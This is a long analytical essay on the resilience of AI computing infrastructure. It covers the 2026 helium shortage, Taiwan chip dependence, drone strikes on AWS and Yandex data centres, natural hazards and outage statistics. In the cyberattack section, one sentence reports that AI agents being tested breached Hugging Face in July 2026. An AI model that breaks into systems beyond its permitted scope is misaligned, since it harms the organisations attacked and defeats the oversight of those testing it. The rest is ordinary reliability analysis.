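Estimates of chipmakers' stocks vary. Richard Brook, another consultant, said they could store about six weeks' supply. An investment analyst quoted by Benzinga (2026) thought TSMC held three to six months' worth and also recycled the gas. These estimates may be closer than they seem, because recycling and other suppliers make a stock last much longer.

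Suppose a factory uses 100 units of new helium a week, holds 600 in stock and loses a supplier that provided 88 of the 100. The stock would last about seven weeks (600/88). If recycling halved the factory's need for new helium to 50 units a week, the weekly shortfall would be 38 units, and the stock would last almost 16 weeks (600/38). If the factory found a new supplier for those 38 units within that time, it would not run out.

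Rationing also protected chipmakers. Kornbluth said suppliers usually cut other users before semiconductor companies. The American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect at most half its normal deliveries, and a University of Chicago laboratory had to consider which of its research magnets to sacrifice. Chipmakers consume about a fifth of the world's helium, so the two thirds that remained after the shock was more than three times what they needed. Spot prices had tripled by the autumn, but chipmakers could easily outbid other buyers because helium is a small part of the cost of an advanced chip.

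The problem was getting the remaining helium to the right factories. Brook told CBS News that semiconductor companies in places such as South Korea and Taiwan had traditionally approved only two sources, Qatar and the American company Exxon. American helium exports rose 70% after the war began. The American share of Taiwan's purchases of helium and similar gases rose from under 4% in 2025 to nearly 60% in the first half of 2026, according to *晶片製造少不了 供應卻吃緊 美能源部將氦氣列關鍵材料清單* in the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

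There seems to be no public report of a chip factory cutting output for lack of helium. TSMC said on 16 April that it had several suppliers and a safety stock and expected no near-term effect (ARY News, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*, 2026). Ten weeks into the shortage, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* credits long-term contracts with gas suppliers. At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption. In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant.

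This evidence can't rule out small production cuts, because disruption could have been narrow rather than "broad", and a company has little reason to announce that it has slowed a production line. One of Polar's three helium suppliers, for example, had restricted deliveries, but Polar was still operating and planning to double its capacity. A serious loss at TSMC or SK Hynix would have been hard to hide, though, because their customers were already waiting for every chip they could make.

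An external event triggered the helium shock, but Taiwan's buyers had become more vulnerable over the years as they nearly doubled their reliance on one country. The risk was already known, since Kornbluth counts four earlier helium shortages. The factories were spared because the chipmakers had at least several weeks to find more gas, whereas a cooling failure can shut down a data centre within half an hour.

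### Growth stops long before service does

Installed chips keep working when the factories stop, so a halt in production affects users much more slowly than an outage does. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, and each year it adds 100 and retires 10. After six months, it would normally have 145 units (100 + 50 − 5). If deliveries stop for those six months, it will have 95, which is 5% less than when the halt began and 34% less than it had planned.

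Existing users might hardly notice if their numbers stayed the same. But if demand grew in line with the planned fleet, each user would get only about two thirds of the expected computing power (95/145). The provider would probably raise prices, limit use or postpone training new models.

The company could reduce the shortfall by keeping old machines longer. Owners often retire working chips because newer ones use less electricity. If the company cancelled all its retirements, it would still have 100 units after six months, minus any that broke.

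Recovery is slow because making up lost deliveries takes extra production. If deliveries resume at the old rate of 100 units a year, the fleet stays 50 units behind its original plan indefinitely. If the factories can raise deliveries by 10%, to 110 a year, catching up takes five years. TSMC's most advanced lines are already fully in use, so they have little room to raise output.

An explosion at Intel's Fab 28 in Israel in October 2026 killed two people and shut the factory for about two weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* (2026) reports that Intel expected to lose about $600 million in revenue over two quarters. Intel has other factories that can make chips of the same generation, but they might not be able to replace the lost output, because demand for server processors already exceeded Intel's supply and a factory may need separate approval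 for each product.

### If Taiwan's factories stopped

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, so losing its factories would be far worse than losing Qatar's helium. Earthquakes are the most frequent threat to those factories and have so far been manageable. TSMC estimated its losses from the January 2025 earthquake at NT$5.3 billion, about $160 million, which was less than 0.2% of its revenue for the year. That estimate covers one company in one earthquake, so it is a poor guide to the damage a stronger earthquake directly beneath a cluster of factories would cause.

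The best-known estimates of the cost of a blockade or a war range from half a trillion dollars to ten trillion, mainly because they measure different things. They come from the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), the research firm Rhodium Group (2022) and Bloomberg Economics (2024).

| Estimate | Scenario | Loss | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association | No output from Taiwan's foundries for a year | $490 billion | Revenue of electronics makers |
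| Rhodium Group | Blockade of Taiwan | More than $2 trillion | Economic activity at risk, before sanctions or a military response |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade of Taiwan | About 5% of world GDP | Output lost in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics | War that draws in the United States | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world GDP | Output lost in the first year |

Bloomberg's war figure is a poor measure of how much the world depends on Taiwanese chips because it also includes a financial shock and the collapse of trade between China and the United States and its allies. These would do enormous damage even if Taiwan made no chips. Rhodium's figure is a better measure, since about $1.6 trillion of it is revenue that companies would lose for lack of Taiwanese chips. But lost revenue overstates the loss to the economy. If a $1,000 laptop can't ship because a $20 chip is missing, its maker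 loses $1,000 in sales but still has the other parts, such as the screen and battery.

All these estimates assume that buyers couldn't replace the missing chips quickly. Chips would be harder to replace than helium. Buyers found other sources within months of the helium shock, but the United States was already the world's largest helium producer. No other foundry comes close to TSMC's size. Going by their shares of foundry sales, Samsung could double its output and replace only about 8% of TSMC's (5.9/72.5). TSMC's factories outside Taiwan would help, but they make a small share of its most advanced chips. The 2021 study estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion.

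Existing AI services would keep running even after a loss on this scale. If the company in the fleet example lost 90% of its deliveries, it would add 10 units a year and retire 10, so its fleet would stay at 100 instead of growing to the planned 280 after two years. Competition for the remaining chips would be intense, and armed forces and governments would probably claim some of them first.

In a blockade, Taiwan could run short of electricity before it runs short of chemicals. It imports nearly all its fuel, generates close to half its power from gas, and has kept only about 11 days' supply of liquefied gas. The closure of Hormuz exposed this risk, because Qatar is also one of Taiwan's main gas suppliers. In April 2026, Taiwan's chip industry association asked the government to stockpile both helium and natural gas, according to IBS Electronics' *taiwan chip industry urges helium and natural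 gas stockpiles backs nuclear restarts*.

### What protection costs

Stockpiling makes the most sense for materials that are cheap compared with the products that depend on them. Helium is cheap enough, but it leaks out of storage, so a long-term reserve needs underground caverns. The US government had such a reserve but sold it in 2024, two years before the war.

Stockpiling finished accelerators is much harder to justify. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of them a year and keeps six months' supply, worth $5 billion, in reserve. If the chips lose 30% of their value each year as better ones appear, the reserve costs $1.5 billion a year. If the chance of a six-month halt is 2% a year, the reserve pays for itself only if it would save the company at least $75 billion in a halt (1.5/0.02). The company would do better to install the chips and use them. Governments might value a reserve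 more highly, because many of the losses in a shortage fall on people who don't buy the chips.

New factories offer longer protection but cost much more. The 2021 study estimated that making each major region self-sufficient in chips would require at least $1 trillion in initial investment and raise chip prices by 35–65%. More modest diversification is already reducing profits. TSMC expected its overseas expansion to lower its profit margin somewhat in the second half of 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive. Companies that avoid this spending get cheaper chips but are more exposed to rare shocks, much as highly optimised tolerance would predict.

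A new factory also removes only some of the dependence. TSMC's Arizona plants spread the risk of an earthquake or a blockade, but they need the same ASML machines as its plants in Taiwan. If the chips have to go to Taiwan for packaging, a blockade could still stop them. Protecting against the loss of Taiwan therefore requires enough packaging, memory and materials elsewhere to match the new fabrication capacity.

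Switching suppliers can also create a new shared weakness. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that the United States is now the main source of helium and similar gases for all three. Before the war, each bought from a different mix of countries, so losing one supplier would have hurt them unequally. Most American helium comes from one facility in Wyoming, and an accident there could now affect all three at once. New sources will take time. A project in Minnesota has found helium but is years from the market, and Russia's large Amur plant has suffered explosions, delays and sanctions.

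New capacity also depends on customers who can keep paying, and the AI industry has few large ones. Several of the biggest also rely on money from their suppliers. Nvidia has invested in xAI, which trains its models on Nvidia chips, and Cen and colleagues found documents describing investment between Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months they covered. The International Monetary Fund warned in its January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update* that disappointment with AI's returns could cause share prices and investment to fall sharply. A supplier that had invested in its customer could then lose orders and the value of its stake at the same time. Most installed chips would keep working, perhaps under new owners, but suppliers might cancel factories that take years to build, leaving the industry with less capacity when demand recovered.

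## War, disaster and sabotage at data centre sites

The war that cut off Qatar's helium in 2026 also damaged data centres. Chipmakers had weeks to find more helium, but drones disabled parts of two Amazon cloud regions within about a day. Six months later, Amazon told customers in those regions that it could not recover some of their data.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf regions

AWS opened a region in Bahrain in 2019 and another in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2022, each with three availability zones. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, unidentified objects hit an AWS data centre in the UAE and started a fire, according to Business Standard. Early the next morning, a zone in Bahrain lost power.

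AWS's notices, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), at first described the Bahrain fault as a "localized power issue" that would take many hours to fix. AWS later raised the estimate to at least a day, and on 3 March it stopped giving one. By then it had announced that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a facility in Bahrain. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

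The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026) gives details from an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. A direct hit on one Dubai building put 14 server racks out of use and affected five more, water got in, and the cooling failed. A second building had an indirect hit and a small fire, which doesn't quite match AWS's public account of two direct hits. If the rack counts are right, the loss of power and cooling disabled far more servers than the drones hit.

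Two of AWS's three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third kept working, but some services there had trouble because they depended on the other two. AWS advised customers in its UAE and Bahrain regions to back up their data and consider moving to the United States, Europe or Asia. The ride-hailing company Careem had an outage, moved its systems overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. Several large UAE banks also had outages, but the connection with AWS was unclear at the time, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*. Reuters later reported, citing an unnamed source, that the AWS outages had affected some banking operations.

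### What customers lost

The Bahrain region failed in stages. After the strike in March, its other two zones were still running. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported a second disruption on 24 March, but AWS didn't confirm whether its buildings had been directly damaged. In April, trouble at a second zone made the whole region unavailable. At the end of that month, AWS suspended billing and said neither region could support customers' applications, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

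AWS described the permanent losses in updates on 15 September, which Markovic (2026) quotes in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

| Location | What happened | AWS's position in September |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, zone 1 | Kept running in March, with some indirect disruption | Recovery work continuing |
| UAE, zone 2 | Badly impaired in March | Cannot restore data held only in this zone |
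| UAE, zone 3 | Badly impaired in March | Recovery work continuing |
| Bahrain, whole region | One zone damaged in March, a second disrupted in April | Cannot restore data held only in this region |

In Bahrain, customers lost any data they had stored only in that region, even if they had spread it over several zones. AWS said the damage spanned "multiple" zones, which does not necessarily mean that drones wrecked all three. Most customers had moved out before the region went offline in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS doesn't seem to have published how many had not, or how much data they lost. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Pingoru's tracker lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, which would make the outage 50 days long, but the region was still down in September.

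A surviving zone doesn't necessarily hold enough to rebuild the data. Suppose a storage service splits each file in half, keeps the halves in two separate zones, and uses a third zone to store a check value calculated from both halves. If any one zone fails, the service can rebuild the file from the other two. If two fail, it has only half the file or the check value, and can't rebuild the file from either. AWS hasn't publicly explained how the Bahrain data became unrecoverable, but it said the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand.

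### Why separate zones failed together

AWS places the zones of a region up to about 100 kilometres apart, far enough to keep a fire or local power fault in one zone from reaching the next, but close enough to copy data between them with little delay. This spacing gives little protection against drones that can cross the Gulf, because several zones are within their range and attackers can deliberately target more than one.

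Reliability engineers estimate the effect of shared causes with the *beta-factor model*, which Karl Fleming developed in the 1970s for nuclear reactors. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from causes that disable all the parts together, and that the rest are independent. If each of three zones is down for a fraction Q of the time, the fraction of the time when all three are down is about

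βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

Suppose each of the three zones is down 1% of the time (Q = 0.01). If they fail independently (β = 0), all three are down together one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. If 5% of failures strike all three together (β = 0.05), that fraction rises to about 0.05 × 0.01, or one part in 2,000. This is about 4.4 hours a year, roughly 500 times as much.

Adding another backup barely helps here, as with the power feeds that shared a basement. A fourth zone would cut those 4.4 hours by less than 0.2%, while reducing β from 5% to 1% would cut them by about 80%. A company that already has three zones should therefore look for what those zones have in common before building another.

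The simple model assumes that a shared cause disables everything, but the drones badly impaired only two of the UAE's three zones. More complex versions allow for partial losses. Long repairs are a bigger problem for the calculation. The two known disruptions to Bahrain's zones began weeks apart and overlapped only because the first zone was still out of service when the second failed.

War can also outweigh every other term. An attack that disabled a whole region for six months once a century would alone keep all its zones down 0.5% of the time, ten times as much as in the example. Nobody knows whether once a century is a realistic rate for the Gulf. AWS's Bahrain region had been open for less than seven years when the war began, so its records contained almost no evidence about how often such attacks happen.

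### Storms, earthquakes, floods and cut cables

Natural disasters don't aim at anything, but some of them cover more ground than a cloud region does.

A severe solar storm is the hardest of these threats to assess. An eruption on the sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives slowly varying currents through long power lines. These currents can lower the grid's voltage and overheat transformers. In March 1989, a storm brought down the Hydro-Québec grid in about 90 seconds and left some six million people without power for nine hours. The storm of May 2024 was the strongest in about two decades, but it caused no large blackout.

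No geomagnetic storm as large as the Carrington event of 1859 has hit a modern grid, so scientists have to model the effects. The insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated in 2013 that such a storm could leave 20–40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years. A year earlier, the grid-standards body NERC had concluded that a severe storm would most likely cause a voltage collapse, which operators could reverse within hours or days. The difference matters for data centres because many store only a few days' diesel for their generators. In 2012 the physicist Pete Riley put the chance of a Carrington-sized storm at about 12% per decade, while David Moriña and colleagues put it below 2% in 2019.

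*Earthquakes* have a better statistical record. The US Geological Survey estimated a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043, or about 4% a year. This estimate covers an earthquake anywhere in the area, and a well-built data centre could survive one. No earthquake seems to have disabled an entire cloud region.

*Floods* have repeatedly exposed poor layouts. When Hurricane Sandy flooded lower Manhattan in 2012, one data centre's generator was safe on an upper floor, but its fuel pumps were in the basement, so staff and customers carried diesel up 17 floors by hand. American flood maps mark land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, or 26% over 30 years. Two data centre zones on the same flood plain share most of that risk.

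*Cable cuts* are by far the most common of these events. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, counts 150–200 faults a year in undersea cables, mostly from fishing and ships' anchors. Traffic usually takes another route. When several cables in the Red Sea failed in September 2025, Microsoft warned Azure customers of slower connections but kept the service running. Places with few cables have fewer alternative routes. A volcanic eruption in 2022 broke Tonga's only international cable, and the repair took about five weeks. Cable cuts don't damage the data centre or its data, so the harm normally ends when the cable is repaired.

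Solar storms might damage many undersea cables at once, because the cables carry electricity to power their signal boosters. The computer scientist Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi warned of this in 2021. Google researchers later measured voltages on working cables during milder storms and concluded that even a Carrington-sized storm wouldn't destroy them. They extrapolated well beyond the storms they had measured, but their estimate is based on data from real cables.

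### Outside intent, inside weakness

A cyberattack is harder to classify than a drone strike because the attacker is outside the organisation but exploits a weakness inside it, such as an unpatched program or a stolen password.

The Danish hosting company CloudNordic lost most of its customers' data to attackers in August 2023. By its own account, some of its servers were already infected when staff moved them to another data centre. During the move, staff connected them to the internal network that managed all the company's servers. The attackers used that network to reach the administration and backup systems, then encrypted both the data and the backups. The wiring mistake would probably have done no harm on its own, but it may have let the attackers spread beyond a few machines.

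Calling a failure like CloudNordic's external makes it look like bad luck and hides a mistake the company could have avoided. But calling it internal treats the attacker as a random fault, even though a determined attacker will look for another way in after the company fixes the first. In July 2026, AI agents being tested breached Hugging Face, which showed that AI infrastructure can also be the source of an attack.

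Distance offers much less protection against cyberattacks than against drones. An intruder with an administrator's password can delete data in Frankfurt and Bahrain within the same minute. To guard against this, operators need backups that the main administrators' accounts can't erase, wherever the backups are stored.

### Whether to spread out

Distance did help when a Russian strike destroyed the hosting company MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv on 23 September 2026. Only about one customer in 20 was affected because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker's article for *Scientific American*, published in Ukrainian by Interfax-Ukraine (2026). MiroHost's founder, Oleksandr Olshansky, told RBC-Ukraine (2026) the next day that about 150 of at least 20,000 customers had not moved or duplicated their systems or had been unable to switch. MiroHost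 had prepared for an attack on its building, whereas most of the AWS customers who escaped had to move their systems while an attack was under way.

Storing a copy of data in a distant region costs far less than keeping computers there ready to use it. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, for example, a second copy of 100 terabytes costs $2,000 a month. Reserving 1,000 accelerators in the second region at $3 an hour each costs about $2.2 million a month, and the company may never need them. Many companies therefore could not afford to keep an AI service running through a strike, even though most could afford to protect their data from one.

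Drone strikes in Russia show how spare capacity can run short when everyone needs it at once. On 8 October, Ukrainian drones hit a large data centre at Sasovo belonging to Yandex, Russia's biggest technology company. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Yandex moved its workloads to other sites but warned customers that they might be unable to create new ones. Strikes also damaged Yandex's site in Kaluga and, three days later, reportedly stopped one in Vladimir, according to *Drone strike knocks Yandex data center offline* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). These sites are hundreds of kilometres apart, so spreading data centres across one country may not be enough to protect a service.

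A company with n equal sites can lose one and still carry its full load only if the sites normally run at no more than 1 − 1/n of capacity, which is 80% for five sites. Industry sources estimated that Russian companies were already using nearly 90% of the country's cloud capacity, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). At 90%, losing one of five equal sites would push the load on the other four to 112.5% of their capacity. President Vladimir Putin has ordered private data centres to make 10% of their capacity available for government use in an emergency, but this reallocates existing capacity without adding any. Some Russian companies are now looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

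AI chips are harder to replace than ordinary servers. Yandex said in 2021 that Sasovo housed two of its three AI supercomputers, and after the strike it declined to say whether they had survived, according to NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company*. Yandex could have copied its models to another site before the strike, but export controls would make new chips difficult to buy.

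Distance also adds delay. Light in a fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a data centre 5,000 kilometres away takes at least 50 milliseconds. A chatbot user wouldn't notice, but a bank's database that waits for a copy there to confirm each of 100 changes in turn would take five extra seconds. The database can carry on without waiting, but then a strike on its own site destroys any changes that have not yet reached the other one.

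Training a single large model across distant sites is harder still. The gradient for a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 4 terabytes at two bytes per number, and a link carrying one terabit a second would take 32 seconds to send it, longer than the whole 20-second training step on Meta's largest clusters. Companies can install faster links or exchange results less often, but a single campus avoids the problem, which is one reason to build AI data centres so large.

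The law can rule out dispersal. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that some Gulf banks, hospitals and government agencies had to keep their data inside the country, so they couldn't legally restore their services abroad. Such rules protect data from real risks posed by foreign courts and governments, but governments can allow exceptions. Ukraine changed its law days before the Russian invasion of 2022 so that state data could move to foreign clouds, and a missile hit a government data centre soon after the war began. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" that remains under Estonian control. This seems much better than having to choose between a copy under foreign control and no copy.

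Operators can also strengthen the buildings. A Russian investment manager quoted in TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* (2026) said protection such as nets and sensors adds 5–10% to a site's cost, while a successful strike can destroy 87% of its value. If these figures are right, spending 10% on protection that always worked would pay off once the chance of a strike over the site's life exceeded about 11% (10/87). Real nets and screens will stop only some drones, which raises the threshold. Operators usually can't shoot drones down or jam their signals without official permission, and some newer drones don't use radio signals.

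The UAE is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant facilities for its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. Construction elsewhere in the Gulf has mostly continued, despite much higher insurance costs and new threats from Iran, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Developers may have decided that demand for computing justifies the risk. But part of that risk falls on customers, who could lose data and services even if insurance pays for a new building.

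## What outage records show about causes

Drones, faulty updates and failed cooling equipment have all put data centres out of service. Several organisations count outages by cause, but their results disagree about which kind of cause matters most, partly because they cover different outages and partly because they classify similar outages differently.

### One institute, three leading causes

The Uptime Institute certifies data centres and advises the companies that run them. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, present three of its samples, each with a different leading cause:

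- In a 2025 survey of data centre operators, 96 named the main cause of their site's most recent significant outage. Power came first, with 45%.
- In a 2026 survey, 403 respondents named the most common cause of outages in their organisation's IT services, wherever the fault had occurred. Networks came first, with 23%, and power second, with 21%.
- Uptime also collected 122 outages in 2025 from news reports, social media and company statements. Damage to fibre-optic cables outside data centres came first.

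All three results could be right. A cut cable can take a whole district offline while every machine in the data centre keeps running, so an operator describing the building's last outage wouldn't mention it. A failed battery unit may stop one company's payroll without making the news.

The news list also misses outages that no reporter noticed, and Uptime leaves out those with negligible effects. The question about data centres drew only 96 answers, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Power's share fell nine points from 54% a year earlier, but a change of that size could easily be chance in samples this small. AI data centres hardly feature. Most of the large ones have only recently opened, and Donnellan and colleagues say the causes of their failures are not yet well understood.

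Uptime's rules for naming a cause also affect the result. It doesn't expect to name a grid failure as the primary cause of an outage, because a resilient data centre should have its own power. If a storm cuts the grid and a generator then fails to start, Uptime would probably name the generator as the cause. This is sensible for operators, who can test a generator but can't repair the grid. But it means the 45% attributed to power includes an unknown number of outages that began outside the building.

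Uptime likewise treats human error as a contributing factor, not a primary cause. In the 2026 survey, 92% of 220 respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages. In the 2025 survey, 87% of 98 respondents said better management, processes or configuration would have prevented their latest one. If any human contribution counted as the cause, very few outages would be attributed to power or networks.

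### A majority that depends on one label

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, collects reports of serious telecoms failures from national authorities. The reports cover the phone and internet networks that connect users to AI services, not data centres. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) sorts 188 incidents into system failures (113), human errors (35), natural phenomena (25) and malicious actions (15). System failures and human errors, if counted as internal causes, account for 79% of the incidents.

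But national authorities also flagged 65 of the 188 incidents as third-party failures, which ENISA describes as incidents that began at, for example, a utility, contractor or supplier. Of those 65, 61 were system failures or human errors. If those 61 also count as external because they began outside the telecoms company, the external share rises from 21% to 54%.

The label may be unreliable. ENISA's *Telecom Services Security Incidents 2019* (2020) reports that authorities applied it to 9% of incidents in 2018 and 31% in 2019. Europe's networks are very unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so part of the increase probably came from a change in reporting.

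ENISA's main categories also hide some outside causes. When a storm brings down power lines and a phone mast's backup battery runs out, ENISA records a natural phenomenon as the root cause and lists the wind, cut cable, power cut and flat battery as details, though an engineer might reasonably blame the battery. On the other hand, the system failures of 2024 include power cuts in which users lost 160 million hours of service, and many of those cuts presumably began at an electricity company.

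### Counting from news reports and status pages

For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues searched the web for outages at 32 internet services in each month from 2009 to 2015 and read the first 30 results of each search. They found 597 unplanned outages and sorted the known causes into 13 groups, including bugs, upgrades, power and natural disasters. They recorded only what a report stated. If a company blamed a configuration problem, they recorded "configuration", although a bug or an operator's mistake might have produced it. This avoids guesswork, but the results depend on how companies describe their own failures.

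Software upgrades were among the most common causes. Gunawi and colleagues also asked why companies with plenty of backup equipment still had outages. They found that redundancy works only if the system detects the fault, switches over correctly and has a working backup, and that many outages came from a flaw in one of these steps. A decade later, Google's London data centre failed at the first step when its controllers didn't detect the loss of power.

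The sample predates today's AI services and favours outages that companies or journalists publicised, so a company that disclosed fewer outages would look more reliable. One social network averaged 23 outages a year, far more than the other services, mostly because it announced so many of them.

Companies' own incident reports don't fully solve this problem. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3,087 reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google published between 2016 and 2024. The Amazon and Google reports did not disclose detailed root causes. Chu and colleagues asked six AI models to sort 95 of Microsoft's reports by cause. The models chose the same category as human readers only 61–74% of the time, although they nearly always found the correct start time when given a few examples. Newer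 models might do better, but a report that describes several causes may have no single correct category.

Financial Express (2026) summarises a more recent tracker from Control Plane, a software company that shares its name with the software that runs a cloud. The tracker lists 18 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between 1 January and 10 November 2026. It ends two days before the Microsoft 365 outage and leaves out smaller clouds and companies that only provide AI models.

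Financial Express gives causes for nine of the tracker's 18 entries. Five involved power, cooling or overheating, two resulted from the drone strikes in the Gulf, and two involved software or configuration. These nine may not be typical of all 18. The labels also don't always include the trigger. Azure's May 2026 outage is listed with the lightning that triggered it, but Google's outage in the Netherlands is listed only as a power or cooling failure, even though it started with a dip in the utility's voltage.

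The tracker lists 62 major outages since January 2020, including 18 in 2026 up to 10 November. The other 44 occurred over the previous six years, an average of about seven a year. At that rate, 2026 would have had about six by 10 November. If outages occurred independently at a constant rate, chance would produce 18 or more only about once in 10,000 such periods. Under Sornette's test, a growing number of failures is one sign of a gradual build-up. But the clouds have also grown, and Control Plane may be recording outages more thoroughly.

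The definition of an outage matters even more. IncidentHub's *H1 2026 Cloud SaaS Reliability Report* lists 30,246 outages in the first half of 2026. It covers many more providers than Control Plane does and counts a fault at just one of Cloudflare's hundreds of local sites as an outage.

### Eight failures and four questions

Giving each outage a single cause leaves out most of what happened. For eight failures since 2024, the table separately lists the trigger, the existing weakness, how the failure spread and what hindered recovery.

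| Failure | Trigger | Latent condition | Means of spread | Limit on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in Virginia, July 2024 | Failed surge arrester on a power line | Protection systems that counted voltage dips | Many sites reacted to the same dips | Reconnection by hand |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty data file | Software that crashed when an input was missing | Release to all customers at once | Repairs to computers one at a time |
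| South Korean government, September 2025 | Battery fire during removal work | Apparently no usable copy of some data | Hundreds of systems relied on one site | Permanent loss of data |
| AWS in Northern Virginia, October 2025 | Two programs acting in an unlucky order | Race condition in address software | Other services relied on the same database | Overload from expired leases |
| AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Several zones within range of one attacker | Hits on more than one site | Damaged buildings and data |
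| Azure in Washington state, May 2026 | Lightning storm | Cooling equipment that locked itself off | The same fault in all three zones | Manual resets and checks on storage |
| Google Cloud in London, October 2026 | Failed underground cable | Sensors on the wrong side of the breakers | Displaced work filled the other zones | Manual switch to another supply |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Peak traffic on reduced capacity | Defect from a July update | Traffic moved from failing servers to healthy ones | Waiting traffic and repairs to every server |

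If the boundary surrounds the organisation whose equipment failed or disconnected, five of the eight triggers are external: the arrester in Virginia, CrowdStrike's file (for its customers), the drones, the lightning and the London cable. If the boundary also includes power networks and software suppliers, only the drones and the lightning remain external.

Classified by latent condition, all eight failures look internal, because in each case an operator or supplier had built or chosen the weakness. This is a stretch for the Gulf, where the weakness is the location of the data centres. Investigators can also find a weakness after almost any failure, and these eight well-documented cases are not a random sample. The table therefore can't show what proportion of outages are internal, but it does show that the proportion depends on which column one counts.

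Some of these failures would also fall into different categories in different datasets. For example, ENISA would probably classify the Washington outage as a natural phenomenon, while an operator answering Uptime's survey might well call it a cooling failure.

### Why the commonest cause may not do the most damage

A count of outages treats a ten-minute fault the same as a six-month loss. In Uptime Institute's survey, the share of operators reporting a significant outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. But Uptime's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) reports that the worst cloud outages became worse even as average availability improved. Some hit several regions at once, so customers who had prepared to move to another region may still have lost service.

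Strikes in the Gulf caused only two of the nine outages that Financial Express describes. The other seven lasted about 102 hours in total. By 10 November, the two Gulf regions had been on the tracker for a combined total of more than 12,000 hours, or 99% of the time for all nine.

Time alone overstates the damage, because the Gulf regions hold only a small part of AWS's capacity. Multiplying the share of capacity lost by the length of the outage gives a fairer measure:

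full-capacity hours lost = share of capacity lost × hours

Suppose a software fault removes 80% of a cloud's capacity for 24 hours, and a strike removes 0.5% for 4,400 hours, or about six months. The software fault removes the equivalent of about 19 hours of full capacity (0.8 × 24), and the strike removes 22 (0.005 × 4,400). By this measure they are almost equally bad, but the software fault would cut off most customers at the same time, for a day. Most customers would never notice the strike, though some of those at the damaged site might lose their data permanently.

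How often each happens also matters. If the software fault happened every year and the strike once in 20 years, the fault would average 19 hours a year and the strike about one.

Ransomware caused three of the ten major outages of 2025 on Uptime's list, including some of the longest. Software or configuration errors caused four, fires caused two and a cooling failure caused one. The software outage at AWS lasted hours, while ransomware stopped the retailer Marks & Spencer's online sales for 46 days and closed the carmaker Jaguar's factories for five weeks.

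### When one year reverses the ranking

ENISA has an unusually good measure of severity. For each incident, it multiplies the number of affected users by the hours they were without service. Naydenov and colleagues' figures give these shares:

| Cause | Incidents, 2023 | Incidents, 2024 | User hours lost, 2023 | User hours lost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% | 60% | 88% | 31% |
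| Human errors | 21% | 19% | 5% | 23% |
| Natural phenomena | 8% | 13% | 2% | 35% |
| Malicious actions | 10% | 8% | 5% | 11% |

The mix of incidents barely changed between 2023 and 2024, but the most damaging category did. In 2023, faulty software changes caused the loss of about 2.7 billion user hours, 70% of the total. In 2024, floods and high winds made natural phenomena the most damaging category. A planner with data from only one of these years might spend the safety budget on software testing or on flood barriers, depending on the year.

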